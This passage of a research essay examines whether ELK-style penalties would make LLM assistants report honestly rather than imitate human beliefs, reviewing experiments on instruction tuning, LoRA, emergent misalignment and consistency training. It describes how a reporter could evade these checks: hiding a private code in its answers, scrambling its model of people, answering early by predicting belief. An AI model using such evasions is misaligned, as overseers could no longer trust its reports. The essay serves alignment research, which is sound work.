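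Hubinger's repair is to check the condition on all possible inputs, so that the rule no longer carries information about the training set. But honest answers and human answers ought to differ on some inputs, because no person would understand some situations. The honest model therefore needs an exemption for questions that a person couldn't be expected to answer correctly. It can't exempt every question that the simulated person gets wrong, because then the two heads could never violate the condition, and the condition would save no bits. The exemption has to specify what a person *should* understand, and that takes bits too.

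The repair allows other attacks. If the simulated person understands nothing, the exemption applies to every question and agreement again saves nothing. Hubinger calls this problem basically fatal to the repaired version. A subtler attack changes the simulated people so that some complicated event never happens. For example, if they never choose to live for a million years, the model doesn't have to work out what they would do in that situation, and no training example contradicts the change.

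Another attack uses cryptographic signatures to make the condition depend on the training data again. The model applies its condition only to documents signed with a key that appears in the training set. If the procedure that searches for violations has seen the data, it can supply real signed documents. People wrote these documents in ordinary language, so the condition again helps to specify language. Hiding the data from the procedure blocks the attack but may make the method impossible to implement with machine learning.

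Hubinger describes the original and the repaired version as a choice between two bad options. He suggests three ways forward but didn't finish analyzing them. Developers could stop training from adjusting the simulated people just to make the world simpler, which in his analysis doubles the cost of avoiding an event without ruling it out. They could also limit the condition to questions about basic facts, if someone can define "basic" without referring to a model of people. Finally, using several rounds of conditions might reduce the composition problem.

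These arguments assume an idealised search over programs that fit their training data perfectly, an assumption Hubinger himself calls somewhat questionable. The actual bit counts are unknown, and gradient descent may never find an attack that works in theory. But the proposal needed a careful balance of bit counts to produce even a tie, and the attacks show many ways that balance could be upset.

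### Applying the idea to an assistant

The proposal has a more basic problem when applied to an assistant. The recipe leaves out knowledge of people until the meaning of words is settled. Ordinary post-training can't follow that order, because it begins with a base model that has already learned about people and language together. A developer who wanted the saving would have to change pre-training, which is far more expensive than post-training, and the change would probably make the predictor worse.

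The ELK report contains a later version of the idea that leaves the predictor unchanged. Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might tell whether the diamond is present by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor's Bayes net are equal, and it would give gibberish if attached to a predictor that used those nodes for something else. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Halving the number of predictors a reporter works with lowers the penalty by one bit, which offsets one bit of the reporter's own complexity.

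Their counterexample is a simulator that stores a description of its predictor and answers nonsense when attached to any other. It works with exactly one predictor and so gets the best possible score. Storing the description takes extra bits, but perhaps not many, because a predictor that simulates physics atom by atom could take enormous computation to run and still be described by a few short laws.

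The penalty has no obvious meaning when the reporter and predictor share a network. It depends on what would happen if someone kept the reporter and replaced the predictor, and an assistant's weights don't divide into those two parts. A developer could treat the weight changes from post-training as the reporter and add them to a different base model. But each base model stores its model of people and an honest translation in its own places, so a 100-bit change that points to either one would probably fail on another network. The penalty relied on imitation transferring between predictors more easily than translation does, and sharing weights removes that difference.

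The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals from a contest, held after the ELK report, for detecting human simulators directly. One group of proposals assumes that a human simulator must contain a description of human reasoning. Developers could test how easily another model learns to predict people from the reporter's activations, or how small a change turns the reporter into a good predictor of people, and penalise reporters that make this easy. ARC objects that a simulator could store its model of people in scrambled form, so that adapting it would be no easier than starting from nothing. The test also wouldn't work for an assistant, because any network that predicts text well is useful for predicting people, whether it answers honestly or simulates a human.

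A commenter on Hubinger's post raised another difficulty, which applies more to assistants than to the SmartVault. Many questions have many true answers, and choosing among them depends on what the person asking cares about. If training requires the honest head to match a person's answer, the head has to predict which true answer that person would give, which looks a lot like predicting the person. Christiano replied that requiring exact agreement was too strict, and that training should penalise only clearly worse answers. Hubinger was more hopeful that a model trained on narrow factual questions would also answer open ones honestly.

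### Making the predictor depend on the reporter

The proposals so far make imitation harder or honesty easier. Another approach makes imitation useless for the main task. ARC's contest received 197 proposals, and one large family of them rewards the reporter when its answers help a second model with a task. In the most common version, the second model uses the answers to guess the predictor's activations. In others, it must predict future observations, or tamper with or defend sensors.

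In the strictest form of the idea, one part of the system sees the observations and answers questions about them, and another part has to forecast the rest of the video from those answers alone. Suppose the thief's photograph of the diamond fools the camera at first but peels off an hour later. A human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, so the forecaster wrongly predicts that the video will keep showing it. A direct translator reports the photograph and the loose tape, which gives the forecaster a chance to predict what happens. Training on forecasts alone therefore favours honest answers, even about scenes that no person could label.

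However, answers can carry information other than their meaning. A reporter could choose between "yes", "yes, it is" and "it certainly is" according to a private code, which the forecaster would learn. ARC thinks this channel is nearly always available. Limiting the reporter to a few fixed answers that must be consistent with one another closes much of it. But people are unsure about many things, and a reporter can still send messages through its answers to those questions. In ARC's example, a reporter could give any account of conditions on the far side of the moon without contradicting its other answers. Leaving out irrelevant questions removes that example, but observation often doesn't settle relevant questions either, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera.

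The other objection is that the restriction makes predictions worse. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A layer of Llama 2 7B passes on 4,096 numbers for each token, which at 16 bits each is 65,536 bits. A network doesn't use all of that capacity, but a forecaster that gets only a few hundred yes-or-no answers will certainly lose something. More detailed answers lose less but leave more room for a private code. And if some of what the predictor computes has no equivalent in human language, even unlimited honest answers can't convey it.

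A loss of this kind conflicts with the ELK report's condition that the modified model should predict about as well as the original. The loss might be small if a short summary in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is in the room, were enough for good forecasts. That is plausible when predicting what happens in a vault, but much less so when predicting text, where the next word depends on the writer's tone, the rhythm of the sentence and many other details that nobody would think to ask about.

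## How small is the change that turns a predictor into an assistant, and does smallness favour honesty?

The first regularizer Christiano and colleagues consider is a penalty on the squared norm of the reporter's weights. The counterpart for an assistant is a limit on how far post-training moves the whole network from the base model. Since 2023, researchers have found that a very small move is enough to make a base model behave like an assistant, but whether it also makes the model honest is a separate question.

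### Why a simple reporter might be honest

The hope is that a direct translator is simpler than a human simulator. The translator only needs a definition of each of a person's concepts in terms of the predictor's nodes, while the simulator also needs a model of how those concepts depend on one another.

Developers could widen this difference by training a reporter to answer just one question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then have to define only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need most of the person's model, because her belief about the diamond may depend on anything she knows about cameras, thieves and locks. A trustworthy answer to even one question would be useful, because developers could require a more general reporter to agree with it.

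The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends only on the person's model, but the translator's also depends on the predictor's model. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor reasons in terms of low-level physics. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, a fairly short rule might pick out a person. If it works with molecules, atoms or fields, the rule gets longer at each step while the simulator stays the same size. Eventually the simulator is simpler than the translator, even for a single question.

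A more exact version uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. People in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they know a few kinds of object by how they behave, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The predictor tracks every cell. To recognise an object, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that forms it, which takes space in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores how the objects behave, which takes much less extra space as they grow. A pattern of a million cells could take up to a million bits to write down, while "moves diagonally at speed 1" stays the same length.

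Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example isn't very realistic and that the finite complexity of the physical world limits it. But they think translation could already be quite complex for existing networks, because their inner workings look complicated. For an assistant, the counterexample matters most for facts the network uses but nobody has written down.

### Four ways to limit the change

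Developers can keep an assistant close to its base model with a low adapter rank, weight decay towards the base weights, early stopping or a KL penalty. A low rank limits the number of independent directions in which each weight matrix can change, but not how far it can move along them. Weight decay towards the base weights limits the total change but lets it spread across all directions. Early stopping favours whatever the network learns first.

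A change can be zero on some of these measures and large on others. If a developer puts the same long instruction in front of every request, the weights don't change, so the first three measures are zero, but the model's answers may change a great deal.

### How little it takes to get an assistant

InstructGPT's developers used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how later researchers reduced that number. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues got strong results with LIMA, a dataset of only 1,030 carefully selected examples.

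In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models with the assistants built from them, token by token. At most positions, both ranked the same token first. Hewitt and colleagues put the figure at 77.7% of the tokens in a desirable answer, so the top choices would differ at about 45 positions in a 200-token answer. Lin and colleagues also tested a method they call URIAL, which places one fixed prompt in front of every request to a base model. It closed much of the gap between the base model and the assistant without changing the weights.

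Agreement on most tokens is weak evidence about honesty, because one token can decide whether an answer is true. Two 100-token answers about whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck could share 99 tokens and reach opposite conclusions. Hewitt and colleagues make a related point about chess. A weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

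To find out how much a model has to learn in post-training, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, on the LIMA answers with the requests left blank. They compared these models and the untuned base models with the same networks trained on requests and answers together. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The untuned Llama won 2.4% of its comparisons and the untuned OLMo won 4.7%. After training on answers alone, each won about 43%.

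That training contained no information about which answer belongs to which request, so the models must have learned this in pre-training. In a second test, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of requests and checked how often a model gave the right answer to a request a higher probability than the answer to the other one. The base Llama model did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The base models could already match answers to requests, but they probably gave other continuations, such as a second request, a higher probability than any answer.

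This test measures relevance rather than truth. A model passes if, when someone asks for a tiramisu recipe, it assigns a higher probability to the recipe than to a biography. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether a base model assigns a higher probability to a true answer than to a popular false one, which would better distinguish a translator from a simulator.

Hewitt and colleagues also got the same base models to follow general instructions by fine-tuning them on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles (571 examples) or solving school maths problems (1,000 examples). When asked how the US states got their names, the poetry-trained model answered in ordinary prose. The Llama model trained on poems won 22.9% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned one, and the one trained on maths won 23.7%. Only training on chess games failed, because the model then answered almost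 every request with a chess game.

### Three rules that never look inside

In their most extreme test, Hewitt and colleagues did no further training and used three handwritten rules to adjust the base model's probabilities as it writes. The first raises the score of the token that ends the answer, and raises it more as the answer gets longer. The second raises or lowers the scores of 15 specific tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it makes "I" and "We" less likely, because base models often use them to begin a needless refusal. The third lowers the score of any token already in the answer.

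The combined probability of a token *w* after the text *x* is

*p*(*w* | *x*) = *p*base(*w* | *x*) · *p*rules(*w* | *x*) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and *p*rules is proportional to *e* raised to the token's total score. A score of 4 therefore multiplies a token's probability by about 55 relative to a token with a score of 0. Suppose the base model gives "and" a probability of 0.5 and the end token 0.01. Once the answer is long enough for the end token's score to reach 4, the two products are 0.5 and about 0.55, and the model stops.

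With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version, up from 2.4% without them. Removing the first rule lowered the rate to 10.4%, removing the second lowered it to 16.3%, and removing the third lowered it to 14.3%.

These rules can't be a direct translator, which by definition reads the predictor's internal state, because they use only the words written so far and the length of the answer. They can't be a human simulator either, because they contain no model of anyone's beliefs and don't use the request's meaning. The base model must therefore already be able to turn a question into a relevant answer, and the rules only make it more likely to do so.

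The version with rules still lost about three comparisons in four, and Hewitt and colleagues say that only one of their three printed sample answers is really good. They tested the rules on Llama 2 7B and couldn't rule out that its pre-training data included instruction examples, in which case the "base" model had already had some of the training that the rules seem to make unnecessary. Instruction tuning also does more than the rules, and this experiment doesn't show what else it does. But it does show that a base model can answer many requests without a new mechanism for answering.

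It is still unclear whether the rules bring out text that follows from the base model's own information about the world or text that a typical writer of such answers would produce. Both kinds of text can end at a sensible length, avoid "I" and repeat few words. The benchmark doesn't settle the question, because a judge that prefers clear and helpful answers may reward a common mistake stated confidently.

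### What a small adapter can hold

One way to judge a limit on training is to measure how much an adapter can learn under it. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, trying a range of learning rates (the size of each training step) for every setting. The supervised data covered instruction following and reasoning.

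High-rank adapters learned these data as well as full fine-tuning did. Lower-rank adapters did too until they ran out of capacity, and then they learned more slowly. To match full fine-tuning, the adapters had to cover the layers that hold most of the network's weights. When Thinking Machines put adapters only on the attention matrices, which carry information between tokens, the adapters did worse even with about the same number of trainable parameters.

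For reinforcement learning on maths problems, rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines explains this by counting bits. A run with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each produces about 320,000 rewards. If each reward carries about one bit, the run can teach the network at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, roughly 0.04% of the network's weights. Earlier work with synthetic data found that a network can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits.

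This has two consequences for honesty. First, even a rank-1 change may have too much capacity to rule out a reporter on grounds of complexity. Its six million bits exceed the size of the invented million-bit model of human reasoning that made a separate simulator seem too complex. Second, if the translator and the simulator solve the same problems, those 320,000 bits do not favour one over the other.

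A low rank may help meet another of the ELK report's conditions, that the modified network should still predict about as well as the original. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 pairs of prompts and answers or about 20 billion tokens of unstructured text. At standard low ranks, the adapters learned less of the new skill but kept more of the network's other abilities.

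Thinking Machines measured how well the networks learned the training task, not how they behaved on unrelated questions.

### Small adapters with broad effects

Training a model on one task can change its behaviour on others, as in emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with code that contained undisclosed security holes. About 20% of its answers to questions unrelated to code were then misaligned, and some expressed a wish to harm people.

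Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested how this effect depends on the size of the change. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code, using adapters of different ranks or full fine-tuning. Then they asked each version eight open-ended questions unrelated to code and collected 800 answers. A second language model scored the answers, and Drake and Eberstadt counted those that were coherent and misaligned.

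| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Rate of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The smallest adapter caused the most misbehaviour on unrelated questions and was among the worst at the skill it was trained on. Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning with four random seeds, and only 0.3% of the answers were misaligned.

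They suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a "persona" the network already has, which behaves badly in many situations and is somewhat able to write insecure code. They identified the persona's activation pattern in the base model, before any post-training. When they added this pattern to another model that shared only the pre-training, 2.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random pattern of the same size.

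Drake and Eberstadt also measured how far training shifted the network's activations on a fixed set of prompts. The rank-1 adapter shifted them 57% as far as full fine-tuning did, although it had only a tiny fraction as many trainable parameters. So the number of trainable parameters was a poor guide to how much the network's computation changed.

They then tested the closest counterpart to the ELK report's complexity penalty. They repeated full fine-tuning with weight decay towards the base weights, to see whether a smaller change would bring out the persona as a low rank had done. It didn't. At decay strengths *λ* of 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.12%, 0.75%, 0.62% and 1.12%. Meanwhile the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, so the penalty was strong enough to stop the network from learning the task, but it didn't make the network learn something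 broader, as limiting the rank had. Drake and Eberstadt ran this test with only one random seed, and it can't show whether the penalty would remove a broad effect that was already there.

The relation between rank and misbehaviour doesn't always hold. In the 7B and 14B versions of the same model, at most about 2% of answers were misaligned at any rank. When Drake and Eberstadt replaced the insecure code with plainly harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning of the 32B model made about 22% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Both small and large changes to the weights can therefore have broad effects.

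*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. A single rank-1 adapter with a large scaling factor of 256 was enough to produce broad misalignment. Training on 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse it, and a second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the network again.

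Their result at 14B shows that the length of the examples can affect which behaviour a small change brings out. It doesn't contradict the flat rates that Drake and Eberstadt found at that size, because the training data were different. Such experiments also take little compute. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), another study of emergent misalignment, a fine-tuning run with a rank-32 adapter took between 20 and 75 minutes on one GPU.

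### What a limit on the change would favour

None of these experiments trained a network to be honest, but they suggest what limiting the change would do. If the base model has a general tendency to report what its own information implies, a low-rank adapter might strengthen it, and a few thousand examples of honest answers could affect questions far from the training data. If the stronger tendency is to write what a well-informed person would say, the same limit could spread that tendency instead. A tight limit on rank did lead to broader effects in the 32B model, but whether that favours honesty depends on which tendency the training strengthens.

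A developer might therefore want to choose the tendency directly, for example by finding the activation pattern for "say what people expect" and pushing the network away from it during training. Drake and Eberstadt tried something similar with the misaligned persona while training the 7B model on the harmful medical advice. The push raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 24.2% to 49.7%, and the increase appeared with all three random seeds. Pushes of the same size in random directions gave between 15.5% and 19.4%. Drake and Eberstadt think the network relied on the persona to fit the medical advice, so it learned to produce more of the persona to compensate for the push.

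## Do penalties on speed, depth and inconsistency still work?

A limit on the size of the change restricts how much post-training adds to a network, but not how the network then arrives at its answers. To address this, Christiano and colleagues consider penalising a reporter for being slow, for relying on results that the predictor computes late, for working with many different predictors, or for giving inconsistent answers across cases. Only the inconsistency penalty can be applied using the answers alone. The other three were designed for a separate reporter, so each needs a substitute in an assistant.

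### Slow answers

The human simulator has to reason through the person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question, while a direct translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. Developers could exploit this difference by capping the reporter's running time or adding it to the reporter's loss.

A time penalty looks open to the objection that defeated the complexity penalty. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to look at many of them to find the diamond, while the simulator's work depends only on the size of the person's net. But Christiano and colleagues think a time penalty holds up better. Many real-world inference problems have no quick exact solution, so a simulator that does the best inference it can keeps improving with more computation time. The translator can reuse the computation the predictor has already done,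 and a larger predictor has done more of it.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a training set that is too easy. If the simulator can match every label with a modest, fixed amount of computation, more computation won't improve its score, and translation will be slower if the predictor is big enough. Very hard questions don't help if neither reporter can answer them, as with an encrypted message. Developers would need questions that the predictor has solved but that human-style reasoning solves only slowly. Translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a dataset of such questions, and they saw more hope of overcoming this counterexample than their earlier ones.

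Hubinger was more sceptical in 2022, arguing that a strong enough preference for speed produces a lookup table, which stores the training answers and is useless on new questions. To prevent that, developers have to add a preference for simplicity, and training may then favour the simulator again because the translator is far more complex. He illustrates the effect on generalisation with balls bouncing in a box. If each ball hits only its near neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only neighbours for collisions, and it fails once the balls start to mix. The simplest program checks every pair and keeps working. A reporter trained for speed could similarly drop the checks that matter in the hard cases.

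He also raised a practical problem. Networks that are only just large enough to fit their training data often do worse on new data than larger ones, so the smallest network that fits may be a bad choice. Depth seems to be different, because developers can use fewer, wider layers over a large range without losing performance. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a blog essay that reviews these arguments, cautions that it isn't clear how directly they apply to neural networks.

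The time penalty mostly stops working for an assistant. Llama 2 7B does roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations per token whether the answer is honest, imitated or random, so the penalty adds the same amount to the translator's loss and the imitator's and can't favour either. The translator also no longer gains an advantage by reusing the network's inference, because with shared weights the imitator can reuse it too.

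An assistant's weights do control how many tokens it writes before it answers. Developers can penalise long reasoning, but this may well work against honesty. If asked whether 1,001 is prime, an assistant could answer "yes", as most people would guess, in a single token. Finding that 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13 takes a few dozen. Here the penalty discourages the assistant from finding something out, which isn't quite the same as discouraging it from reporting what its network already knows. If the network has the fact after one forward pass, the honest answer and the imitated one are both one token long, so the penalty favours neither. It would favour honesty only if imitation took more tokens, as when an assistant spends 200 tokens working out what a grader wants to read.

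### Results that the predictor computes late

The predicted footage is the last thing the SmartVault's predictor computes. A human simulator needs that footage, while a translator needs only the predictor's earlier computation of where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, and penalize it for all the computation needed to produce them. They would also penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work. In their example, a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked that out, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the rip will show on camera.

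The speed penalty fails when a person's belief is settled before the facts are. For example, a thief might rig the camera to always show a diamond and only then decide whether to steal it. People watching the footage will think the diamond is safe, whatever the thief does next. A dishonest reporter can say the diamond is safe as soon as it establishes either that this is true or that people will think so, which lets it answer sooner than an honest reporter. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training set, training can produce a reporter that uses it.

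Several entries to the ELK contest tried to limit what the reporter reads in other ways, and the Alignment Research Center found a counterexample to each. A reporter that chooses its own small set of activations can still take the same shortcut. Fixing the set in advance fails if the predictor stores something like a list of claims about the world, in which a given fact has no fixed place. Giving each of many reporters a random subset fails if imitating a person takes far fewer activations than answering honestly, because then nearly every subset that allows honest answers also allows imitation. Another proposal compresses the predictor's state so that it can be used to answer questions but not to work out what a person will see. However, the most compact summary may be the list of answers a person would give, including the mistakes.

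All of these proposals assume that the predictor stays in the same layers. In an assistant, post-training can rewrite the early layers, so a computation at layer 25 of the base model may move to layer 10. Suppose a developer allows early exit, in which the network stops at an intermediate layer once an output head there is confident, and adds a penalty of 0.01 for every layer used. The penalty is 0.10 for an answer from layer 10 and 0.25 for one from layer 25. Training can reduce the penalty by 0.15 by moving the imitation to the earlier layer, whether or not the answer is honest.

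Freezing layers restores a fixed meaning of "early". If post-training leaves the first 24 of Llama's 32 layers alone and trains only the last eight, the activations at layer 24 are the same as the base model's. A developer could keep both versions of the last eight layers, one for predicting text and one for answering questions. Running both would take about 25% more computation per token, far less than processing a passage again with a second network, and the text-predicting version would have exactly the base model's loss. This helps meet the ELK report's other conditions. But freezing doesn't make the trained layers read facts in preference to people's beliefs, because each layer adds its results to a running total, which also includes whatever the first 24 layers have worked out about what people would say.

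The order of computation may also be unfavourable in a text predictor. The SmartVault's predictor has to work out the scene before it can render the footage, but a language model can often predict the next sentence from what the writer seems to believe, without settling whether the belief is true. For example, a company's report might announce record profits in its first line, while a table further down implies a loss. Copying that line takes fewer steps than adding up the table, so a penalty on depth would favour the claim of record profits, which a hurried reader would also believe.

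### Working with only one predictor

The penalty on working with many predictors relies on a translator being specific to one predictor's internals, while a simulator needs only the predicted footage. Christiano and colleagues turn this into a formula that developers could optimise:

penalty = *C*(*θ*) − *C*(*θ*′) + ‖*ρ*‖²

*θ* is the real predictor's weights, and *C* is the size of a predictor's weights plus the degree to which the reporter gives implausible answers when attached to it. *θ*′ is the predictor with the lowest *C*. If the real predictor has a size of 1,000 and the simulator works just as well with a stripped-down predictor of size 200, the difference in *C* between *θ* and *θ*′ is 800. The translator works only with the full predictor, so its difference is 0. Each reporter's penalty also includes the size of its own weights, ‖*ρ*‖².

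The earlier counterexample to this idea was a simulator that stores a description of its predictor. In his 2022 work on circuit priors, Hubinger described one that stores much less. It stores only the predictor's size, 1,000, which takes about ten bits, and gives nonsense answers whenever the predictor is smaller. The smallest predictor it works with then has a size of 1,000, so its difference is also 0.

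His proposed repair counts the logic gates in the reporter and subtracts the gates in the smallest predictor that gives right answers with it. The reporter with the lowest score wins. In an invented example, the predictor has 1,000,000 gates, 300,000 of which model people, the translator has 1,100,000 and the simulator has 600,000. On a plain gate count, the simulator wins by 500,000. Under the repaired rule, the translator wins with a score of 1,100,000 − 1,000,000 = 100,000. The simulator gives right answers with only the part of the predictor that models people, so it scores 600,000 − 300,000 = 300,000. Having the simulator check the predictor's gates one at a time doesn't improve its score, because each check adds one gate to both the reporter and the smallest predictor that passes. The rule still fails if translation is complex enough. With a translator of 2,000,000 gates, the simulator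 wins by 700,000.

The advantage the rule gives the translator equals the size of everything in the predictor other than its model of people. In a SmartVault, that could be most of the predictor. In a language model it is probably much less, because the model of people needs to include knowledge of boiling points and French cities to predict what people write about them. That leaves whatever the network has learned that people don't know, and the training questions don't draw on this knowledge because people have to be able to answer them.

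A rough test would be to add the weight change from post-training, or an adapter, to another model of the same shape. If the two models were pre-trained separately, the change would probably fail to transfer, whether it pointed to facts or to beliefs about people. If they share their pre-training, either kind should transfer, as Drake and Eberstadt's misaligned persona did to a small extent. The test would therefore measure how closely related the two models are, and a penalty based on it would not separate honesty from imitation.

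Moving the change that post-training made to the network could still reveal whether it installed a general way of drawing on the network's contents or a store of approved answers. A developer could continue pre-training a copy of the base model on documents that revise a few hundred facts, then add the original assistant's change to the copy. If the answers follow the revised facts, post-training installed the general method. A well-informed human simulator would also pass this test, since it would answer as a person who had read the new documents would.

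Contest entrants also suggested penalising reporters that are easy to adapt to other predictors. The Alignment Research Center rejects this because the disguised simulator scrambles its model of people, which makes it hard to adapt. For assistants, the penalty would fail even without the disguise, since honest and imitating versions both contain a model of people.

One prize-winning proposal is to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each, and to penalise the difference between successive reporters instead of the size of the final one. Translation may be the simplest way to answer questions about a very simple predictor, so the first reporter might be honest. Adapting an honest reporter slightly should then require a smaller change than replacing it with a simulator. ARC connects this with a common hope among machine-learning researchers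 that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest.

The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, very different way of modelling the world. It might start out simulating a grid cell by cell and later add rules about whole moving objects. The new kind of representation needs its own translator from the start, and a simulator of human answers may be simpler to add. The resulting reporter could be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and imitate people about the rest. An assistant version of this setup would repeat post-training at successive checkpoints of pre-training. But the hope that the first reporter is honest seems weaker for text, because even a very weak language model already predicts what people write.

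### Answers that have to fit together

A human simulator answers each question separately and as convincingly as it can, and no single answer reveals that it is simulating. But its answers across many cases can fail to make sense together as descriptions of one world. Christiano and colleagues work through a numerical example.

A thief will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over some set of action sequences, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. Some of these sequences have a feature X, such as reading one memory location repeatedly, which can corrupt neighbouring memory as a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned this, so given X it puts the chance of tampering at 49%. A person can notice X but doesn't see its significance, and leaves the chance at 1%. So when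 X is present, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, while the person gives it 2%.

The simulator takes the footage from the predictor and the interpretation from the person. In half of the cases with X, the diamond looks safe. The person sees two equally likely explanations, tampering and a successful defence, so the simulator gives each 25%.

| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
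|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | about 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | about 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | about 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |

Christiano and colleagues put the simulator's probability of both tampering and successful defence at 0.5% among cases where the diamond looks safe. Over all the cases with X it is 0.25%, and either figure is far below 6%. The simulator's answers imply that tampering and successful defence are negatively correlated, although nothing in the vault need make them so. The correlation exists because the person treats them as rival explanations of the same picture.

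A real vault might have the resources for only one of the two, and then the honest answers would be negatively correlated too. The simulator's correlation would still be more negative if the person underestimates how often the diamond will look safe, and less negative if the person overestimates it, so developers can work out in advance which direction to penalise.

This check is the only one of the four penalties that carries over to assistants intact. It requires no access to the network's internals, and it works the same way whether the answers come from a separate head or from a network whose every weight has changed. A tester could give an assistant 1,000 case files with feature X, ask of each whether there was tampering and whether the diamond is safe, and count the answers. The translator would report tampering in about 490 cases, a safe diamond in about 10 and both in about 5. The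 simulator would report tampering in about 250, a safe diamond in about 250 and both in 2 or 3, compared with about 62 if its two answers were independent.

### Training for consistency

Recent experiments have trained assistants for simpler kinds of consistency. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) worked on models that answer a question correctly when asked directly but change their answer when the user mentions a mistaken opinion. Their first method, from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, takes the model's answer to the plain question and trains it to give the same answer when the prompt also contains the opinion. Their second method, which is their own, penalises the squared distance between the network's activations on the two prompts, averaged over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts end with. The activations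 for the plain prompt come from the model before this training.

To test whether matching activations could help at all, the researchers first copied activations in Gemma 2 2B from the plain prompt into the run on the prompt that included the user's opinion. The unaltered model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time. Copying one layer raised this to 65%, and copying all layers raised it to 86%. Because the copying happens while the model runs, these figures indicate what perfect matching over the prompt might achieve, not what training achieved.

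Both consistency training methods made four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer, by similar amounts. Training on the model's own answers didn't reduce accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and raised it by about two standard errors on the two 27-billion-parameter models. Training on older answers from a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave worse results almost everywhere. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, training on answers worked better than the other consistency method.

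Consistency training rules out a reporter that says what *this* user believes, but not one that says what a typical person believes, because the user's remark doesn't change that. It trains the assistant to match the answer it gives without the remark, even when that answer is wrong. If that answer repeats a popular mistake, the training teaches the assistant to repeat the mistake more firmly.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked more of consistency and used it to produce the labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that a base model finds predictable from one another. For each claim, the model sees all the other claims with their labels and gives a probability that this claim's label follows. The score of a set is

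*U* = *α* × sum of log *p*(label *i* | claim *i*, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

where *α* sets how much predictability counts. The second term is there because labelling every claim "true" is highly predictable and worthless. It counts cases such as two different answers to one sum that both carry the label "true". The search starts from about eight random labels, repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most probable, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the change only if the score rises. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the labels it ended up with.

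This method matched fine-tuning on correct labels at judging solutions to school maths problems. On TruthfulQA it did so with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 but fell somewhat short with the 8-billion one. It also beat commercial chat models by a large margin, which suggests that ordinary post-training leaves some of a network's knowledge unused. But the chat models answered without any examples, so part of the gap may come from the format of the task.

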